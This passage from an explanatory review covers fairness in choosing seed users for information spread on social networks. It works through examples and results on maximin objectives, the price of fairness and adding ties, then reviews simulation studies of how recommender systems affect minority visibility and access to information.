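This can be shown for simple contagion by deciding at random, in advance, whether information would cross each tie, and deleting the ties it would not cross. The seeds then inform everyone still connected to them. A new seed adds only the people connected to it whom no other seed reaches, and that group can only shrink as other seeds are added. This is true for every outcome of the random draws, so it is also true on average.

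The 63 percent guarantee follows from diminishing returns. Suppose the best *k* seeds would reach *R* people, and the greedy algorithm's seeds so far reach *G*, a shortfall of *R* − *G*. Adding all *k* of the best seeds would reach at least *R* − *G* more people. Their separate gains add up to at least as much, so at least one of them would gain at least (*R* − *G*)/*k*. The algorithm's next choice gains at least that, which removes at least 1/*k* of the shortfall. After *k* steps, the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of *R*. That is 25 percent for two seeds and 35 percent for ten, and it approaches 1/e, or 37 percent, as *k* grows. Estimating reach from simulations weakens the guarantee slightly.

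### How maximizing reach opens a gap

Suppose the majority has two hubs, one with 50 contacts and one with 40, and the minority has one hub with 10. The contacts are all different people with no other ties, so the majority has 92 members and the minority 11. Information crosses each tie with 20 percent probability, and two people, the seeds, are informed first.

The largest hub informs 10 of its 50 contacts on average, so seeding it reaches 11 people including the hub, and the greedy algorithm chooses it first. Seeding the hub with 40 contacts would then reach 9 more people, while seeding the minority's hub would reach 3, so the algorithm chooses a majority hub again. This solution is also optimal, so a better algorithm for the same objective would not help the minority.

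| Seeds | Majority members reached | Minority members reached | Total | Majority reach | Minority reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both majority hubs | 20 | 0 | 20 | 22% | 0% |
| Largest hub and minority hub | 11 | 3 | 14 | 12% | 27% |
| All three hubs | 20 | 3 | 23 | 22% | 27% |

Moving one seed to the minority means the information reaches six fewer people. With three seeds, this conflict disappears because the minority's hub is the best remaining choice once both majority hubs are seeds. Whether fairness reduces total reach therefore depends partly on the number of seeds.

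### Protecting the worst-off person or group

Fish and colleagues would choose seeds to maximize the lowest probability that any individual hears the information, while *Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization* would maximize the reach of the worst-off group. With two seeds in the example, the group version chooses the largest hub and the minority's hub, which raises the lowest group reach from zero to 12 percent. Under the individual version, all pairs of seeds tie at zero, because one hub's contacts hear nothing whichever pair is chosen. With three seeds, the individual version chooses all three hubs, and the lowest probability rises to 20 percent. In their experiments, Fish and colleagues avoided ties at zero by using only the largest connected part of each network.

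They chose the minimum because maximizing total reach can neglect a disadvantaged group even when helping it would not lower the total. Suppose 100 people in two equal groups have no ties at all, and half of one group already has the information. Informing another 25 people raises the total to 50, whichever group they come from. Choosing them all from the uninformed group makes reach 50 percent in both groups, while choosing them all from the other group makes it 100 percent there and leaves the uninformed group at zero.

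Fish and colleagues proved that maximizing the minimum rules out this kind of neglect whenever extra seeds could raise the lowest probability in the worse-off group. The example of 100 people does not meet this condition, because 25 seeds cannot inform all 75 who lack the information. The minimum stays at zero, so this rule does not help choose the seeds either.

The other target in *Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization* requires each group to do at least as well as it would alone with its share of the seeds. This target can be impossible to meet. In the two-hub example, the majority's share rounds up to two seeds and the minority's to one, but the campaign has only two seeds in total.

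*Fairness in Influence Maximization through Randomization* (2020) analyses a compromise in which seeds are chosen by lottery. In the two-hub example, a campaign could always seed the largest hub, then give the other seed to the minority's hub with 59 percent probability and otherwise to the hub with 40 contacts. Both groups then have an expected reach of 16 percent, and the expected total is 16.5 people instead of 14. In any single campaign, however, the minority's reach is either 27 percent or zero.

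### Why the greedy guarantee no longer applies

Maximizing the minimum reach across groups can produce increasing returns. *Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization* shows this with four people in two groups of two. If one person in each group is a seed, both groups have a reach of 50 percent. Adding a third seed leaves the minimum at 50 percent, because the other group has not changed. Adding the fourth raises it to 100 percent. The same person can therefore add nothing as the third seed and 50 points as the fourth, which contradicts diminishing returns. A greedy algorithm considers one seed at a time, so it cannot account for the gain from adding two together.

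Fish and colleagues found that the loss from choosing seeds greedily can be very large, even in a simple chain of people. In a chain of 13 with a 50 percent chance of transmission at each tie and two seeds to place, the greedy algorithm puts the first seed in the middle. The people at the ends are six steps away, so each has a 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent, chance of hearing. A second seed can help only one end, so the lowest chance in the chain stays at 1.6 percent. Placing the seeds fourth from each end would put everyone within three steps of a seed and raise the minimum to 12.5 percent. The ratio between the two minimums grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

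No other efficient method is likely to offer a guarantee like the greedy one for the worst-off individual. *Fast algorithms to improve fair information access in networks* (Windham, Wendt and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an earlier proof that an efficient algorithm that always achieved some fixed fraction of the best minimum would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The group version is easier to approximate when there are many more seeds than groups. *Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization* treats each group's reach as a separate objective with diminishing returns. Its algorithm sets a common target for all groups, searches for seeds that meet it, and raises or lowers the target depending on the result. As the ratio of seeds to groups grows, the guarantee approaches the usual 63 percent. When there are about as many groups as seeds, no efficient algorithm can guarantee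 a good approximation unless P = NP.

### Methods that work in practice

A method with a poor worst case can still do well on real networks. Fish and colleagues proposed a method called Myopic, which estimates each person's probability of hearing the information, makes the person with the lowest probability a seed, and repeats. They tested it on six networks of 803 to 8,638 people, with up to 100 seeds. Myopic raised the lowest probability more consistently than the alternatives. It also appeared to achieve higher average reach than TIM+, an algorithm designed to maximize reach, on the three networks where they compared this, but it was about ten times slower.

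Windham and colleagues later found that part of this success came from the first seed. The earlier tests had started with the person who had the most ties, which gave the methods a substantial advantage before they selected anyone. The new tests started every method with the same randomly chosen person.

Their collection of 174 networks includes 44 social networks, along with biological, economic, technological, transport and information networks. How far information spreads at a given transmission probability depends on how dense the network is, so they set the probability separately for each network. For medium spread, for example, they chose the probability at which a single random seed reaches half the network on average. They scored each method by how much the minimum probability of receiving the information rises per added seed, for up to ten seeds.

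Myopic had the best average score but was not the best on every network. It tends to choose people at the edge of the network, who may be too far from other disadvantaged people to help them. In dense networks, finding someone with few ties and seeding that person's best-connected contact often worked better. In very sparse networks, seeding the person farthest from all existing seeds did well.

Windham and colleagues trained a model to predict from a network's structure which of five fast methods would suit it. At medium spread, the chosen method scored about 20 percent lower than Myopic on average but was about 76 times faster. Results varied widely, and the chosen method beat Myopic on 34 networks. Always choosing the best of the five would have reduced the average loss to about 9 percent, so wrong predictions caused some of the loss. Myopic is slow because it has to repeat its simulations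 after every seed. On a Google+ network of about 87,000 people, even the slowest of the five methods tested there was 96 times faster than Myopic.

For groups, *Efficient Approximation Algorithms for Fair Influence Maximization under Maximin Constraint* (September 2025) describes a two-step algorithm. The first step uses the greedy method to make a separate list of seeds for each group, chosen to maximize reach within that group. The seeds can come from outside the group. This step keeps the usual guarantee because reach within a single group still has diminishing returns.

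The algorithm then merges the lists in one of two ways. It can take one name from each list in turn, starting at the top. With *m* groups, this uses roughly the first 1/*m* of each list. The names at the top add the most reach, so this part gives at least 1/*m* of the full list's reach. The guarantee is therefore about 63 percent divided by *m*, or 32 percent for two groups. Alternatively, the algorithm can compare the next name on every list and choose the one that most improves the worst-off group's reach. This usually works better in practice, but it has a guarantee only when no ties connect the groups.

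### How many people standard methods leave worse off

Sekara, Dotu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and mitigating bias in algorithms used to disseminate information*, compared each person's access to information under standard seeding methods with that person's access under random seeding. They call a person vulnerable if information reaches them less often under a standard method than under random seeding. They also compared how soon it arrives, treating the arrival time as infinite for anyone it never reaches.

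Simulations of information spread covered ten real networks, including Indian villages, email, scientific collaborations and Facebook friendships, with hundreds to tens of thousands of people in each. Four methods each chose 1 percent of the people to inform first, either by number of ties or by position in the network's core. Compared with choosing those people at random, up to 69.8 percent of a network received information less often, and up to 79.2 percent received it later. Most of those affected had few ties or were at the network's edge. On artificial networks with a few large hubs, 47 percent of people were worse off under all four methods, so switching from one to another would not have helped them.

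These figures measure how many people are worse off, but not by how much. In the two-hub example, a contact of the minority's hub has about a 3 percent chance of hearing the information when both seeds are random, and no chance when both are majority hubs. That person is vulnerable by this definition, but random seeding would have been little better for them. The benchmark is also an average over many random draws, and any single campaign with random seeds would leave many people out too, though not the same people every time.

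Sekara and colleagues then searched for seeds that combine high reach with few vulnerable people. Their algorithm starts with 100 sets of seeds, some from standard methods and the rest random. It repeatedly combines and alters them, and keeps those that offer the best trade-offs. Accepting 1 percent less reach reduced the number of vulnerable people by about 1.9 percent in a network of political blogs, 3.3 percent in the email network, up to 10.6 percent in the collaboration networks and 24 percent in the Facebook network. They conclude that equity need not reduce reach by much.

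The evidence supports the narrower claim that the first improvements in equity require little loss of reach. Even in the Facebook network, a 1 percent loss of reach left about three-quarters of the vulnerable people vulnerable. In the collaboration networks, the standard methods did not come close to the best available reach, so a better search could improve both reach and equity. This is useful to a campaign, but it reflects a weakness in the standard methods as well as a small trade-off between reach and fairness.

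### The price of fairness

The price of fairness is the reach that a campaign gives up to meet a fairness requirement. Some studies express it as a ratio and others as a percentage. In the two-hub example, reach falls from 20 people to 14, which is a ratio of 1.43 or a loss of 30 percent.

*Efficient Approximation Algorithms for Fair Influence Maximization under Maximin Constraint* reports the percentage of reach lost compared with an algorithm that only maximizes reach. The table gives some of its results for the version that compares the next names on the lists.

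| Network | Grouped by | Smallest group | Loss with 10 seeds | Loss with 30 seeds | Loss with 50 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antelope Valley health network | Gender | 49% | 4.2% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| University of Vermont, Facebook | Faculty or student | 12% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| UC Santa Cruz, Facebook | Faculty or student | 10% | −0.4% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Twitch | Age | 47% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
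| Enzymes | Category | 2.3% | 14.4% | 11.6% | 11.4% |
| Proteins | Category | 3.2% | 21.9% | 18.0% | 14.7% |

A negative loss, which occurs once, means that the fair seeds reached slightly more people than the algorithm designed to maximize reach, which only approximates the maximum. The large losses all come from two biological networks, which have tiny smallest groups and only seven or eight ties per node, compared with about 50 per person in the university networks. Seeds chosen for total reach tend to inform the minority anyway when a network is dense, but reaching a very small group in a sparse network can take seeds that add little elsewhere. Reaching a small, thinly connected minority in a human population might reduce total reach just as much, but these results don't show whether it would.

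*Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization* measured the price of fairness in four networks of homeless young people, drawn from surveys for an HIV prevention programme. The price was mostly between 1.05 and 1.15, which means a 5 to 13 percent loss in total reach. Each network had only 60 to 70 people and 15 seeds, so a campaign could easily spare a few seeds for small groups. In simulated networks of 500 people with 25 seeds, the price of maximizing the worst-off group's reach was above 1.4 when the groups were geographic regions and below 1.2 for the other groupings.

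In theory, maximizing the worst-off group's reach can reduce total reach by an unlimited factor. *Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization* proves this with a network containing a hub, its contacts, and a separate pair of connected people. One member of the pair is a group of one, and everyone else belongs to the other group. Suppose the hub has 1,000 contacts, each transmission has a 20 percent chance of success, and the campaign can seed one person. Seeding the hub reaches 201 people on average but cannot reach the group of one. To maximize the worst-off group's reach, the campaign must seed the other member of the pair, which reaches an average of 1.2 people. The lowest group reach rises from zero to 0.1 percent, while the large group's reach falls from 20 percent to 0.1 percent. Few people would call that outcome fair, so the example is as much an objection to this target as a measure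 of how much reach fairness can sacrifice.

Lotteries do not remove this worst case. *Fairness in Influence Maximization through Randomization* shows that the price can still grow in proportion to the size of the network, although it can never exceed *n*/*k* for *n* people and *k* seeds. This limit holds because any *k* seeds inform at least themselves, and no campaign can inform more than *n* people. For 1,000 people and ten seeds, the price is at most 100.

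Estimates of how much total reach is lost by requiring fairness vary because the loss depends on the conditions. It tends to be small when there are many seeds, when the groups have similar or overlapping networks, or when the goal is a modest improvement. It is large when a campaign has very few seeds and must use one on a small group with little connection to anyone else.

### Fair chances and fair outcomes

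Seeds often benefit directly from being chosen, for example through free training or early access to a service. A campaign may therefore want each group to have a fair share of both the seeds and the information that spreads from them. *Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization* (Du, Meng and colleagues, October 2026) shows that these aims can conflict.

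The smallest example has two groups of three people. In group A, everyone knows everyone else. In group B, two people know each other and the third has no ties. Each seed adds one unit of benefit to itself and to each of its contacts. With one seed in A and one of the connected pair in B, the average benefit is 1 in A and 2/3 in B. Making B's isolated member a seed as well raises B's average to 1, but B then has two seeds and A has one. No choice of seeds in this network equalizes both the number of seeds and the average benefit across the two groups.

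Du and colleagues also calculated the expected gap for two groups of equal size when the seeds are a random selection within each group. It has one part that depends on the difference in seed rates and another that depends on the network. If both groups have the same seed rate π, only the network part remains:

gap = γ × (*m* − 1) × (*p*_A − *p*_B) × π.

Here γ is the benefit a person gets from each contact who is a seed, *m* is the size of each group, and *p*_A and *p*_B are the chances that two members of the same group know each other. In one simulation, γ is 0.3, *m* is 500, *p*_A is 0.04 higher than *p*_B, and a tenth of each group are seeds. Members of group A have about 20 more contacts in their own group, two of whom are seeds on average. Each seed adds 0.3 units of benefit, so the gap between the groups is about 0.6 units. Closing this gap on average requires a seed rate in B nearly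 ten percentage points higher than in A. If ties between the groups are much more common than ties within them, the correction reverses, and giving A more seeds helps B.

Planners who know the network can do better than random selection by changing who becomes a seed while keeping each group's share of seeds the same. Du and colleagues' algorithm does this by swapping seeds within groups. On Pokec, a social network with 1.6 million users in their data, choosing the best-connected 1 percent of each gender as seeds left a gap of 0.1 units. The swaps almost eliminated the gap and kept 99.14 percent of the total benefit. In an artificial network where newcomers to one group formed four ties and newcomers to the other formed one, closing the gap kept only 66.4 percent of the total benefit. In another artificial network, no set of seeds with equal shares could close the gap.

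These results assume that benefits add up and travel only one step, so they do not apply to information that people either have or lack. Du and colleagues also simulated simple contagion. When each tie had a 5 percent chance of transmission, three of four networks showed a clearly larger gap with nearly equal seed rates than with rates that were allowed to differ. None of the networks showed this at a 1 percent chance.

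### Adding ties

Instead of choosing different seeds, a platform could add ties, for instance by suggesting contacts. Suppose a tie connects the largest hub in the two-hub example to the minority's hub, and the seeds remain the two majority hubs. The minority's hub then has a 20 percent chance of hearing the information, and each of its ten contacts has a 4 percent chance. On average, 0.6 minority members hear it, compared with three if their hub were a seed, but nobody in the majority loses access. In *Promoting Fairness in Information Access within Social Networks*, Liu, Zehmakan and colleagues (2025) argue that ties are a more lasting remedy. Seeding has to be repeated for every campaign, and often nobody controls where information starts.

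Ties between people matter most when anyone may have something useful to pass on. Bashardoust, Friedler and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Access Disparities in Networks using Edge Augmentation*, therefore look at the chance that information passes between each pair of people, and add ties to raise the lowest of these chances. A few well-chosen ties improved access for the least advantaged people more than five times as much as random ties did, and reduced the gap in advantage between people by more than 82 percent.

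The length of the shortest route between two people is an imperfect guide to the chance that information passes between them. If each tie transmits with a 50 percent chance, two people linked only by a direct tie have a 50 percent chance of informing each other, while two people linked only through three shared contacts have a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.25)³, or 58 percent. Liu and colleagues account for multiple routes by treating each tie as an electrical resistor of one ohm. A person with low total resistance to everyone else has many short routes through the network. The greedy method for choosing ties takes time that grows with the cube of the network's size, but their faster approximation can handle networks with millions of people.

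Swift, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Maximizing Fair Content Spread via Edge Suggestion in Social Networks*, choose a few connection suggestions for each user from those a platform already generates. Requiring exactly equal reach makes the problem very hard, because even determining whether a solution exists is NP-complete. Allowing a small gap makes it manageable. On a network of half a million people, their method reduced the gap from 3.9 to 0.04 percent and increased spread by 43 percent. These figures come from a calculation that assumes users accept the suggestions and counts only the most likely route to each person, so they do not measure the effect of real suggestions.

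### Simple contagion and known networks

Most of these results assume simple contagion, in which hearing from one contact is enough. If people need to hear from two contacts, seeding one of them may inform no one else, while seeding both informs a third person, so returns can increase even when the goal is total reach. Kempe and colleagues' guarantee covers their threshold model only because random thresholds restore diminishing returns on average, and it does not extend to fixed thresholds of two or more. In the two-hub example, every contact knows only one hub, so with a threshold of two the information would not spread beyond the seeds, and the fair and unfair choices would both reach two people.

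Adding a tie may also do less under complex contagion, because a single link between groups supplies only one source. Results from Du and colleagues hint at how much the rule matters. When they made the benefit depend on the share of a person's contacts who are seeds, instead of the number, equal seed rates gave nearly equal outcomes even though one group had more ties. However, their rule has no threshold. Sekara and colleagues leave complex contagion to future work.

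The methods also require data on who is connected to whom. Sekara and colleagues expect missing ties to harm their algorithm no more than standard algorithms, but they did not test this. People at the edge of a network may be the hardest to record, and a method cannot direct information to someone missing from the data. One alternative is to choose people at random and ask each to name a contact, which tends to find well-connected seeds. Another is to add a few more random seeds. Both avoid the cost of mapping the network, but neither is designed to find the people with the least access.

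## Simulations of recommender systems

Methods for choosing seeds run once, whereas a recommender system runs each time someone opens an app, and each run changes the data used in the next. A small advantage can therefore grow, even if the algorithm does not use group membership. Researchers study this process mostly in simulations, because platforms rarely disclose which posts or accounts they considered but did not recommend. Most of these simulations measure how visible creators are, so they provide indirect evidence about access to information.

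### The contact suggestion loop

Many platforms suggest friends of friends. The loop has four steps:

1. The algorithm finds accounts that a user's contacts follow but the user does not.
2. It ranks them, often by how many of the user's contacts follow them.
3. The user follows one of them.
4. Everyone who follows the user is now two steps from that account, so it can appear among their suggestions in the next round.

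Recommending accounts within two steps of a user favors well-connected accounts. An account with 500 followers is within two steps of everyone who follows any of the 500, so it appears in many recommendation lists. Each new follower then brings it within two steps of more people.

A minority can gain or lose from this process. Suppose 30 percent of accounts belong to the minority, every account follows ten others, and both groups choose nine of the ten from their own group. Minority accounts then receive 34 percent of all follows. If the algorithm suggests a random contact of a random contact, they receive 37 percent of suggestions. If minority members instead choose only six of their ten from their own group and the majority still chooses nine, the minority receives 25 percent of follows and 22.5 percent of suggestions. In both cases, the suggestions exaggerate an existing imbalance.

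### When a minority gains or loses visibility

Espín-Noboa and colleagues studied a single ranking with no feedback loop. They generated networks of 2,000 accounts in which new follows went more often to accounts that already had many followers. The minority made up 10 to 50 percent of accounts, and each group's preference for its own members ranged from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning no preference. They then ranked the accounts with PageRank, which gives high scores to accounts that other high-scoring accounts follow, and with Twitter's Who-to-Follow algorithm.

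The minority fell short of its population share in the top ranks when the majority preferred its own members, and usually exceeded it when the majority preferred the minority. A group with too few places in the top 5 percent often had too few in the top 80 percent as well, so longer lists did not help much. When follows depended only on popularity, individuals' ranks were still unequal, but each group's share of places matched its share of the population. The advantage of popular accounts therefore opens a gap between groups only when people also prefer their own group (homophily) or the other group.

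In *Link recommendations*, Ferrara, Espín-Noboa and colleagues (2022) added a feedback loop. Each simulated network had 1,000 accounts, and the minority made up 30 percent of them in most tests and 10 to 40 percent in others. In each of 30 rounds, every account followed the algorithm's top suggestion and dropped one existing follow at random. The average account followed about 30 others, so by the end roughly 60 percent of its follows would have come from the algorithm. They measured visibility as the minority's share of the top 10 percent of accounts by PageRank.

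Three of the five algorithms compared (a count of two-step routes, Who-to-Follow, and a personalized PageRank that favours accounts near the user) mostly left the minority's visibility unchanged, but large losses were more common than large gains. A fourth, which suggests accounts that follow the same people as the user, often changed visibility sharply in either direction. The fifth, Node2Vec, assigns each account a position in a mathematical space and suggests the one nearest the user's. It had smaller effects and was the only algorithm that made follower counts more equal over time.

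Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, started with a sample of 500,000 users of the Spanish social network Tuenti. They divided the users by age and altered the groups and ties to create further networks, with minorities of 10, 30 and 45 percent. In each of 20 rounds, a fifth of users received three suggestions from among their friends of friends and accepted about one, and no one dropped a tie. They measured exposure as the share of suggestions that named a minority account.

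A minority that preferred contacts from its own group received more than its population share of suggestions, and its share grew. This also happened when both groups chose about 90 percent of their contacts from their own group, as in the first example above. A minority that preferred the majority received less than its population share, and its share fell slightly further over time. The effects were strong with collaborative filtering, which infers suggestions from the choices of similar users, and with a method based on random walks through the network. They were weak when the system suggested random friends of friends or used a method that gives less weight to popular contacts.

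| Preferences at the start | Minority in top ranks, single ranking (Espín-Noboa and colleagues) | Change after 30 rounds, three similar algorithms (Ferrara and colleagues) | Minority's exposure over 20 rounds (Fabbri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the majority prefers its own group | Below its population share | Little change | Not tested |
| Only the minority prefers its own group | Above its share | Little change | Rises |
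| Both do, equally | Below its share | Falls | Not tested |
| Both do, the minority more strongly | Can match its share | Rises | Rises |
| Both prefer the other group | Usually above its share | Falls | Not tested |

In the last row, where each group prefers the other, the minority usually starts with more than its share of the top places, so the algorithms may be reducing that excess rather than pushing the minority below its share.

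A group's gain can also go to very few of its members. In Fabbri and colleagues' network with a homophilic minority of 10 percent, the minority as a whole was doing well after five rounds, but its best-connected 1 percent had more than three-quarters of the group's exposure.

### The homophily trap

Espín-Noboa and colleagues suggest that minority members should connect more with each other where the majority is homophilic. But Oliveira, Neuhäuser and Karimi (2024) show in *Stronger together?* that connecting more with each other can leave a small group with fewer ties, which they call the homophily trap.

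In their model, two minority members have a tie with probability *h*, the minority's preference for its own group. Raising *h* makes ties between the groups less likely, by half as much. Suppose a network has *N* people, *n* of them in the minority, and *h* rises by a small amount δ. The average number of ties then changes as follows:

change for a minority member = δ × [(*n* − 1) − (*N* − *n*)/2]

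change for a majority member = −δ × *n*/2.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the change in the minority's position relative to the majority:

δ × (2*n* − *N*/2 − 1).

This is negative when *n* is less than (*N* + 2)/4, or about 25 percent of a large network. The majority's homophily does not affect the threshold.

For example, in a network of 1,000 people with a minority of 200, raising *h* by 0.1 gives each minority member about 20 more ties inside the group and 40 fewer outside it, a net loss of 20. Majority members lose 10 each, so the minority falls further behind. If the minority has 300 members, each gains 30 ties and loses 35, a net loss of 5, while majority members lose 15. The minority's relative position therefore improves, even though its members have fewer ties than before. Oliveira and colleagues say that the average number of ties per minority member rises when the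 minority is 30 percent of the population, but by their formula it rises only when the minority is more than about a third.

The two pieces of advice conflict because the models make different assumptions about whether minority members can replace ties to the majority. Espín-Noboa and colleagues fix the total number of follows, so minority members who avoid the majority follow other minority members instead. In the homophily trap, a small group has too few members to replace the lost ties. The first assumption seems closer to follows on a platform, where a user can always find another account. The second seems closer to friendships, which depend on whom people can meet.

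The trap can arise without an algorithm, so it could exist before a platform recommends any connections. It also concerns only the number of ties. Under simple contagion, people with fewer ties have fewer chances to hear a piece of information, but the value of a tie depends on what the other person knows.

### How early reactions become later exposure

Popularity ranking creates a feedback loop within a single post's lifetime. When a few users happen to react to a new post, it moves up the ranking, so more users see it and some of them react too. A post that nobody noticed in its first hour stays low in the ranking, so few users see it later.

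*Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) simulated this loop with 1,000 agents over 30 days, in hourly rounds. An active agent posted with 30 percent probability, commented with 50 percent and reacted with 20 percent. To comment or react, it picked a post at random from a feed of up to 12 posts from the last 36 hours. Comments counted as posts and could also appear in feeds. Agents had about 20 ties on average, though a few had many more, and the ties never changed. Posts did not differ in quality and agents had no preferences, so differences in visibility could come only from the ranking, the network and chance.

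Three of the six recommenders drew on posts from the whole platform. One ranked posts by time, another by popularity (a weighted count of reactions and comments), and the third used collaborative filtering, which showed each agent posts liked by the 50 agents with the most similar likes. Two others reserved up to 60 percent of the feed for followed accounts and ranked posts by time or popularity. The last combined several signals, including recency, whether the agent followed the author, and past likes. The table gives averages over ten runs. A higher Gini index means that fewer posts or creators take most of the places in the feed.

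| Recommender | Posts shown at least once | Creators shown at least once | Gini, posts | Gini, creators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts, newest first | 38.5% | 99.6% | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| All posts, most popular first | 1.8% | 29.2% | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Collaborative filtering | 99.4% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Followed accounts, newest first | 93.1% | About 100% | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Followed accounts, most popular first | 74.3% | About 100% | 0.84 | 0.73 |
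| Combined signals | 97.6% | About 100% | 0.46 | Slightly above 0.37 |

When the simulated recommender ranked all posts by popularity, more than two-thirds of creators never appeared in anyone's feed. Two hours after publication, a post's popularity already had a 0.98 correlation with its later exposure. The agents reacted to posts at random, so success came from luck rather than quality, and having more ties did not help creators.

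When feeds consisted mainly of posts from followed accounts, ranked by popularity, far more posts circulated, and the correlation peaked at 0.77. The popularity score that had rewarded luck in the other feed now favored hubs, because their posts competed in more people's feeds. The best-connected 5 percent of creators reached a share of users up to about 40 percentage points higher than when the same feeds showed the newest posts first.

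Collaborative filtering kept recommending every creator in the simulation, but this result depends heavily on the users' reactions being random, which left no lasting pattern of taste for it to learn. On real platforms, many people like the same popular items, and collaborative filtering tends to favour those items further.

Morini and colleagues repeated the tests with other networks, feeds of 6 to 24 posts, longer simulations and up to 10,000 agents. The main differences between recommenders remained. In the largest populations, however, ranking posts from followed accounts by popularity became almost as selective as ranking all posts by popularity. The researchers kept network density constant, so agents in a population ten times as large had about ten times as many contacts. People do not follow ten times as many accounts when a platform grows tenfold, so the change may partly reflect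 the number of contacts rather than the platform's size.

*Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) reports a related pattern on a live platform. In Bluesky's custom feeds, identical posts tended to get more exposure when the feed had shown their author before.

### How the loop can divide groups

Akpinar and Fazelpour (2024), in *Authenticity and exclusion*, simulated 1,000 researchers on social media. Unlike Morini and colleagues' agents, these researchers belonged to one of two groups, with 20 percent in the minority. The groups were equally interested in professional posts but differed in their interest in two other topics. The ranking imitated a part of Twitter's system that uses shared contacts, similar interests and past interactions to predict how likely two users are to interact.

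The differences over other topics also affected who saw professional posts. Majority users reacted less often to minority users' posts on those other topics, so the algorithm predicted less interaction between the two groups. It then showed majority users fewer of the minority's professional posts, which gave them fewer chances to interact and lowered the next prediction.

When users mostly followed their own group, the minority's professional posts received 72 percent as many recommendations as the majority's, and the gap widened over time. With random ranking or ranking by topic alone, the minority was still behind, but the gap did not keep growing. The comparison shows how much of the disadvantage comes from the network and how much the feedback loop adds.

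### Ranking and the quality of information

Ranking posts by popularity could improve accuracy if people react mainly to reliable posts, or spread errors if they do not. In *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026) found that the result depends on how posts spread on a platform. They simulated 10,000 agents on four types of platform and compared feeds that ranked the newest posts first with those that ranked the most reshared posts first. Each post had a quality score from −1 to 1 for how informative it was, and agents reshared a post only if its score exceeded their personal minimum.

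| Type of platform | Posts seen by anyone, newest first | Posts seen by anyone, most reshared first | Average quality seen, newest first | Average quality seen, most reshared first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate communities, like Reddit | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Friends, groups and pages, like Facebook | 8.8% | 5.0% | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Followed accounts, like Twitter | 7.5% | 3.5% | 0.42 | 0.48 |
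| Everyone can see everyone, like TikTok | 16.9% | 0.2% | 0.38 | 0.03 |

In the Facebook and Twitter models, a post had to pass through several people's judgement to spread widely, so a high reshare count was a sign of quality and ranking by it helped. In the TikTok model, every post went straight into every agent's feed, which held only ten posts. The first posts to collect reshares filled the feeds and kept later ones out, whatever their quality.

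The figure of 0.03 is the average of ten runs, which ranged from −0.24 to 0.44. Agents saw fairly good information in some runs and bad information in others. Popularity ranking made the quality of that information depend on luck, much as it did for visibility in Morini and colleagues' simulation.

The Reddit result is weaker evidence. The model had 10,000 users but only 2,000 links between users and communities, so at least 80 percent of users belonged to no community. Each simulation ran for 10,000 activations, or about one per user. Few posts reached anyone, so the ranking had little to reorder. These settings, rather than the structure of communities, may explain why the simulations showed no effect.

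The TikTok model is far simpler than the app. It ranked posts by reshares alone, without personalizing the ranking or penalizing older posts. An age limit, such as the 36 hours used by Morini and colleagues, would at least eventually remove the posts that took an early lead.

### What simplified agents can show

Simulations are useful for showing that a cause is sufficient to produce an effect. Morini and colleagues' agents reacted at random, so their results show that popularity ranking can concentrate attention without any difference in quality. In a simulation, researchers can also change only the ranking and count the posts nobody saw. Outsiders can seldom do either on a real platform.

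The size and speed of the effects are much less informative. Akpinar and Fazelpour gave past interactions a large weight in their ranking partly so that results would appear within 10,000 steps. Their simulation shows that the mechanism can widen the gap, but it doesn't estimate how fast the gap grows on Twitter. Similarly, a round of contact suggestions does not correspond to a day or a month.

Some assumptions could also reverse a result. Fabbri and colleagues tried several rules for how users choose which suggestions to accept and found little difference, but none of the rules considered which group the suggested person belonged to. If users prefer suggestions from their own group, an algorithm that offers a balanced list could still produce a segregated network. The simulated users also never made friends outside the platform, changed how they posted to suit the algorithm, or left because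 their feeds were dull.

### From creators to receivers

A drop in a user's visibility does not by itself show who loses access to information. Suppose a nurse with 50 followers, 40 from the majority and 10 from the minority, posts a job vacancy, and a ranking algorithm cuts the post's audience by half, to 25. If the algorithm drops only majority followers, all 10 minority followers still see the post, but if it drops the 10 minority followers and 15 from the majority, none of the minority followers see it.

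Under some conditions, visibility and access are the same. Bashardoust and colleagues assume that ties are mutual and that information is equally likely to cross a tie in either direction. Under simple contagion, one person's news is then as likely to reach a second person as the second person's news is to reach the first, because both depend on whether an unbroken route connects them. If everyone has something useful to share, a person whose news reaches few people also hears little.

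Follows on a platform can be one-way, so this equality does not hold there. In Ferrara and colleagues' simulation, every account gained one follow and dropped one in each round, so a minority that lost its top places still followed as many accounts as before, though not the same ones. Losing visibility would reduce the information its members received only if they relied on one another for it. The simulation did not test whether they did.

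Feeds can move inequality among creators and inequality among readers in opposite directions. When the feed ranked all posts by popularity in Morini and colleagues' simulation, agents who logged in at the same time saw nearly the same 12 posts. Visibility was extremely unequal among creators, but readers had almost equal access to the few posts that circulated. Collaborative filtering gave creators similar visibility, but different readers could see quite different posts.

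Akpinar and Fazelpour examined who received the recommendations. Majority users made up 45 percent of a minority user's followers on average, but received only 15 percent of the recommendations of minority users' professional posts. The direct loss of information therefore fell mainly on majority users, who missed minority users' work even on the topics the minority knew best. Minority users wrote about half of the posts on the topic that most interested them, but only 5 percent of the posts on that topic that were recommended to majority users. Minority users would lose access in the same way if most job vacancies came from majority users and the ranking kept majority users' posts from them.

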